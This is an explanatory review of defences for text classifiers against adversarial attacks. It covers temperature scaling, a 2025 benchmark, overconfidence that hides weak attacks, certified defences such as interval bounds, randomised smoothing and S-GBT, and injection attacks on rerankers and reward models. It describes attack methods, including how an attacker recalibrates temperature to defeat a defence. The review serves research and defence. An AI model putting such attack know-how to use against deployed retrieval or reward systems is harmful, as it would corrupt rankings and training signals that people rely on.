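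P(c) = exp(l(c)/T) / sum of exp(l/T) over all labels

With scores of 2 and 0, the probability of the first label is 88% at T = 1 but only 55% at T = 10. The probability reaches 88% at T = 10 only when the scores are 20 apart. The model therefore keeps learning from texts it would already classify with high confidence at T = 1.

These methods need no synonym list and no search for harmful changes, so they hardly slow down training.

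### The benchmark of 2025

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) compared seven existing defences: PGD, FreeLB, TAVAT, Flooding-X, two kinds of label smoothing and training-time temperature scaling. They added a variant of temperature scaling, TTSO++. They excluded ASCC and DNE because a defender usually doesn't know which synonyms an attacker will use.

The benchmark uses BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a text-embedding encoder. Its six datasets are SST-2, MR, MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases), SciTail (inference with two labels), and SIQA and CSQA (multiple-choice questions that need common sense). Wang and Lin attacked every item in the test sets, whereas many papers use a small sample. They used TextFooler and TextBugger at their default settings. For SIQA and CSQA, they report results only for RoBERTa under TextFooler.

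The table gives results for DeBERTa on the original SST-2 test set. The success rates are calculated from the two accuracies.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | TextFooler's success rate | Accuracy under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.22% | 8.57% | 91.0% | 39.65% |
| FreeLB | 95.22% | 10.32% | 89.2% | 44.10% |
| Label smoothing | 95.22% | 22.24% | 76.6% | 54.48% |
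| Temperature scaling | 95.66% | 55.02% | 42.5% | 65.84% |

None of these defences lowered clean accuracy, but training on altered word vectors gave little protection. With PGD, one such method, accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 was only 8.73%, and on MR, PGD reduced DeBERTa's accuracy under attack from 9.94% to 5.35%. PGD was also the slowest method, taking 6.3 times as long as training without a defence for RoBERTa on SST-2, compared with 2.6 times for FreeLB and 1.1 times for label smoothing or temperature scaling.

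TTSO++ scored 56.07% in the same test, 19 sentences more than ordinary temperature scaling. It adjusts the temperature to the entropy H of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty:

T = 10 + 0.5 × H

This adjustment may be too small to explain the improvement that Wang and Lin credit to it. With two labels and natural logarithms, H cannot exceed 0.69, so T stays between 10 and 10.35. Their results table also has no error bars to show how much scores vary between training runs. In one passage, they write that uncertain texts get a lower temperature, but their formula gives these texts a higher one.

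Temperature scaling helped much less outside film reviews and paraphrases. On SciTail, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 47.04% to 55.13%. On SIQA, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy only from 57.98% to 59.21%, while TAVAT reached 62.33%.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark does not cover SNLI, MNLI, SQuAD or CoNLL-2003. SciTail is its only inference dataset, and none of its tasks requires a model to copy an answer from a paragraph or label several names in a sentence. Because MR and SST-2 overlap, similar results on the two provide little more evidence than one result would. TextFooler and TextBugger test only for oversensitivity.

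Wang and Lin left out LLMs because, in preliminary tests, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) classified unaltered text less accurately than the encoders. They argue that high accuracy under attack or a low attack success rate would be misleading for a model that classifies unaltered text poorly. They also mention the cost of running such large models.

Their concern is reasonable, but they could address it by reporting clean accuracy beside the other figures, as they do for the encoders. It also applies less to stronger LLMs, since GPT-4o's clean accuracy on SST-2 in the experiment by Formento and colleagues was about the same as DeBERTa's here. A practical obstacle to testing the benchmark's defences on commercial LLMs is that they change the training, which outside researchers usually cannot do.

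### High scores from an overconfident model

A defence can raise accuracy under attack without making the model harder to fool, which Raina and colleagues call an illusion of robustness. This happens with attacks that rely on the model's confidence, such as TextFooler.

Suppose a classifier's score for "positive" is 4 points above its score for "negative", which gives a confidence of 98.2%. Deleting one important word reduces the gap to 3 points and the confidence to 95.3%, so the attack starts with that word. Setting the temperature to 0.1 after training increases the gaps to 40 and 30 points, and both confidences then round to exactly 100% at ordinary computer precision. The attack can no longer distinguish the important word from the others, although the change doesn't alter the label the model chooses for any text.

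Raina and colleagues demonstrated this with DeBERTa on the Rotten Tomatoes excerpts (MR). The table gives average confidence on unaltered text and accuracy.

| Model | Average confidence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.08% | 88.96% | 17.82% | 20.42% |
| The same model with a low temperature | 99.98% | 88.96% | 54.35% | 59.29% |
| PGD | 97.56% | 88.24% | 19.92% | 26.70% |
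| PGD with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 88.59% | 58.02% | 64.45% |

The first two rows show the same trained model. Any text that fools the ordinary version also fools the overconfident one, so the 36.5-point gain under TextFooler comes entirely from the attack failing to find those texts. The gain under BAE was much smaller, from 31.39% to 37.71%.

Extreme underconfidence can also interfere with an attack. A very high temperature at test time kept the model's confidence always close to 50% and raised its accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, from 20.11% to 32.18%.

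Researchers can also create an overconfident model by accident. Raina and colleagues traced the effect to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradients in some adversarial training methods. Gradients ordinarily shrink as a model becomes more confident, which slows training. Rescaling probably keeps the updates large, so the model's confidence keeps rising. Anyone who saw only the scores for PGD with normalisation might conclude that adversarial training had worked very well.

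An attacker can undo the effect by changing the temperature again before searching. According to Raina and colleagues, a simple recalibration removes most of the apparent gain, and a temperature chosen for the attack removes nearly all of it. They recommend this check for every robustness evaluation.

The check requires the raw scores or very precise probabilities. Without them, an attacker could use an attack that needs only the predicted labels, or prepare the altered texts using an undefended copy of the model. In the low-temperature example, every text that fooled the undefended copy would also fool the defended model.

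### Has the leading defence faced such an attacker?

Wang and Lin argue that temperature scaling succeeds partly because it avoids the illusion of robustness. But their main experiments run both attacks at default settings and don't include an attacker who adjusts the temperature, so they don't show how much of the gain is real.

On MR, temperature scaling raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.94% to 47.84%, a gain of 37.9 points. Raina and colleagues gained 36.5 points on the same dataset, with the same kind of model and attack, without making the model any harder to fool. A gain of this size could therefore come from real robustness, a weaker signal for the attack, or both.

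Wang and Lin describe the temperature of 10 as a training setting. If the model ran at a temperature of 1 during the attack, it could be extremely overconfident. A model that reached 97% confidence at T = 10 would have scores almost 35 apart, and at T = 1 its confidence would be within a trillionth of 100%. Their models may not have learned scores that far apart, but someone should check this before treating the results as evidence of robustness.

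TextFooler made an average of 91 queries when attacking BGE-M3 on SST-2, and 163 when the model had temperature scaling. Wang and Lin interpret a higher number as a sign that a model is harder to attack, but an attack that got little information from the confidence scores would also need more queries.

Raina and colleagues, who identified the illusion, report that the defence, training at a high temperature, improves genuine robustness, including against attacks that the model did not encounter in training. Researchers could check whether this holds on the benchmark by attacking the same models again with an adjusted temperature, with a method that uses only the predicted labels, and with texts prepared on undefended copies.

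### Guarantees from interval bounds

A certified defence doesn't depend on a weak or badly tuned attack, because its guarantee covers all allowed changes. Checking these changes one at a time is impractical even for a short text. If each word in a 20-word review has eight synonyms, there are 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 billion billion.

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculate the range of values each number in the network could take. In an invented example, an attacker can replace "superb" with "great" and "film" with "movie" in the review "superb film". Each word has a vector of two numbers, a and b, and adds 2a − b to the review's score. A score above zero means "positive".

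| Word | a | b | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| great | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| film | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| movie | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

For the first word, a lies between 2 and 3, and b between 0 and 2. For the second word, a lies between 0 and 0.5, and b between 1 and 1.5. Adding the ranges puts the total of a between 2 and 3.5 and the total of b between 1 and 3.5. The lowest possible score is therefore

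2 × 2 − 3.5 = 0.5

This is above zero, so none of the four versions can make the classifier output "negative". The review is certified for this list of synonyms.

The bound is much lower than 3, the lowest score of any real version. The calculation combines the low a of "great" with the high b of "superb", although no allowed word has both. If the bound had been −0.5, the review would not have been certified even though every real version was safe. Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a layer that learns to arrange the word vectors so that these ranges fit the synonyms more closely.

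They tested their method on IMDB and SNLI, and on SNLI the attacker could change only the hypothesis. A guarantee that the answer stays the same is not always desirable on SNLI, because a near-synonym can change the correct label, as in the earlier example with "dog" and "hound". A model certified to keep its answer for every word on the list would then be guaranteed to be wrong on at least one version of the hypothesis.

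Interval bounds also widen at every layer of a network. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for them on BERT, because their width grows exponentially with depth. Its own method, CISS, had a certified accuracy against word substitutions of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, about seven points above the next best method on each.

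Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack limit the true value from opposite sides. If both refer to the same model, texts and allowed changes, then

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy against the worst allowed changes ≤ accuracy under a particular attack

A large gap between the two measured figures may mean that the bounds are loose, that the attack is weak or both.

### Votes over random copies

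Randomised smoothing works with deep networks because it doesn't need to track the calculations inside them. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and returns the most common label. Some methods replace words with random synonyms, and others hide words at random.

Hiding words can guarantee that a small change to the text won't change the predicted label. Suppose each copy of a 20-word review keeps four words and hides the other 16. An attacker who changes one word affects only the copies that include it, which are 20% of all possible copies. If the model originally labelled 75% of the copies "positive", at least 55% will keep that label, so "positive" remains the majority label. This holds for any replacement word, so the defence needs no synonym list.

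The guarantee depends on how many words are changed. With two changed words, about 37% of the copies include at least one of them. The "positive" share could then fall to 38%, so the vote no longer guarantees the result. The system also has to estimate the original share from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

When the copies use random synonyms, the guarantee covers only replacements on the chosen list. SAFER, one such method, connects words through chains of synonyms, so its random copies can contain words with quite different meanings from the originals. In a comparison in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its settings increasingly favoured robustness.

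DNE also combines predictions over random versions of a text, but Zhou and colleagues present it as a practical defence and contrast it with certified methods.

### S-GBT and what its accuracy measures

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit how much a model's output can change when its input vectors change. Let δ be the change in the input, M a bound on the output's slope in each direction and T a bound on how fast that slope changes. For each output F,

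|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ sum of Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ × sum of Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

The training penalises large values of M and T. An earlier method by two of the same researchers, GBM, used only M.

The formula does not support the paper's claim that the second term gives a tighter guarantee. M limits the slope everywhere in the allowed region. If that region contains the straight path from x to x + δ, the first term alone limits the total change, and adding a term that is never negative cannot tighten the bound. Penalising T may still help in practice by making the model smoother.

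The bounds also don't cover the complete recurrent classifier. For that model, Bouri and colleagues calculate T only for the last step in each reading direction, although an attacker can change earlier words too.

The abstract refers to "certified robust accuracy", but the reported scores are accuracies under three attacks. The table shows results for a convolutional network under PSO, an attack that searches for combinations of replacements. IBP stands for interval bound propagation.

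| Defence | IMDB, clean | IMDB, under attack | Yahoo! Answers, clean | Yahoo! Answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 1.4% | 72.6% | 4.9% |
| IBP | 81.7% | 75.9% | 63.1% | 54.8% |
| GBM | 90.2% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| S-GBT | 79.4% | 92.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% |

S-GBT scores higher under attack than on unaltered text because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the model had already classified correctly. Multiplying the two scores gives its accuracy under attack over all texts, about 73% on IMDB and 57% on Yahoo! Answers. On unaltered text, it is roughly ten points less accurate than the undefended network on both datasets.

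S-GBT scores higher under attack than on clean text in 10 of 12 comparisons, and no other defence does so in any. The paper describes the same selection of texts for every defence, but the other defences' figures may therefore be percentages of all texts rather than of the selected ones. If so, GBM did better than S-GBT on both datasets. If not, GBM's accuracy over all texts was about 76% on IMDB and 49% on Yahoo! Answers, and S-GBT was ahead only on Yahoo! Answers.

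The guarantee would assume up to eight replacements per word, all within a distance of 0.5 from the original word in the GloVe vector space. PWWS and PSO, two of the three attacks in the experiment, take their replacements from the dictionaries WordNet and HowNet. The guarantee would not cover dictionary synonyms that are missing from the GloVe-based list.

### Protection against one attack and weakness to another

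Defences often work best against the kind of change used in training. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on film reviews that DeepWordBug had misspelled. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug attacks rose by 17.3 points, from 20.11% to 37.43%, but its accuracy under TextFooler attacks rose by only 4.5 points.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, tested whether training BERT on slightly altered word vectors helps it answer SQuAD questions when sentences are added to the passage. They also used unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 as extra unlabelled data. The table gives F1 scores.

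| Model | Unaltered questions | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.4 | 71.1 | 61.0 |
| BERT with vector training | 92.4 | 72.5 | 63.5 |

The trained model did slightly better on all three sets, but it still lost almost 29 points under AddSent, compared with about 30 before. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement under attack came from better general reading comprehension, and that the training does not defend against added sentences. This is plausible, since the training makes small vector changes that leave the paragraph's content intact, while AddSent adds to it.

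The vector training helped with rare words. On SQuAD 2.0, a similar model gained 2.2 points on the questions and paragraphs with the most rare words and 0.9 points on those with the fewest.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found a similar separation in newer models that score texts. They tested retrievers, which search a collection for relevant passages; rerankers, which order the retrieved passages; and reward models, which rate an LLM's answers during its training.

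One group of attacks changed words or characters in a bad text to raise its score, and another inserted new content. In sentence injection, the attacker added an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and succeeded if the score rose at all. In query injection, the attacker added the user's query to an irrelevant passage and succeeded only if that passage ranked first.

The table gives attack success rates for the reranker, which is based on an LLM with 0.6 billion parameters. HotFlip, the gradient-based attack, could make up to 512 edits, and failed attempts are counted as 512 edits in the average.

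| Training | HotFlip | Average HotFlip edits | Sentence injection | Query injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 62 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Against HotFlip swaps | 88.3% | 178 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Against inserted content | 100% | 52 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 94.5% | 151 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training the reranker against word swaps nearly tripled the number of edits HotFlip needed but barely changed the reranker's vulnerability to inserted content. Training it against inserted content nearly eliminated successful injections of both kinds but made it slightly easier to fool with word swaps. HotFlip's success rates remain high partly because Tamber and colleagues gave it a very large budget so that they could compare the number of edits.

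The combined training also included PGD and simple misspellings. It protected the reranker against both groups of attack without lowering its performance on ordinary searches, although HotFlip still usually succeeded. The separation was weaker for reward models, where training against inserted content reduced sentence injection from 2.33% to 0.03% and also raised the average number of HotFlip edits from 94 to 142.
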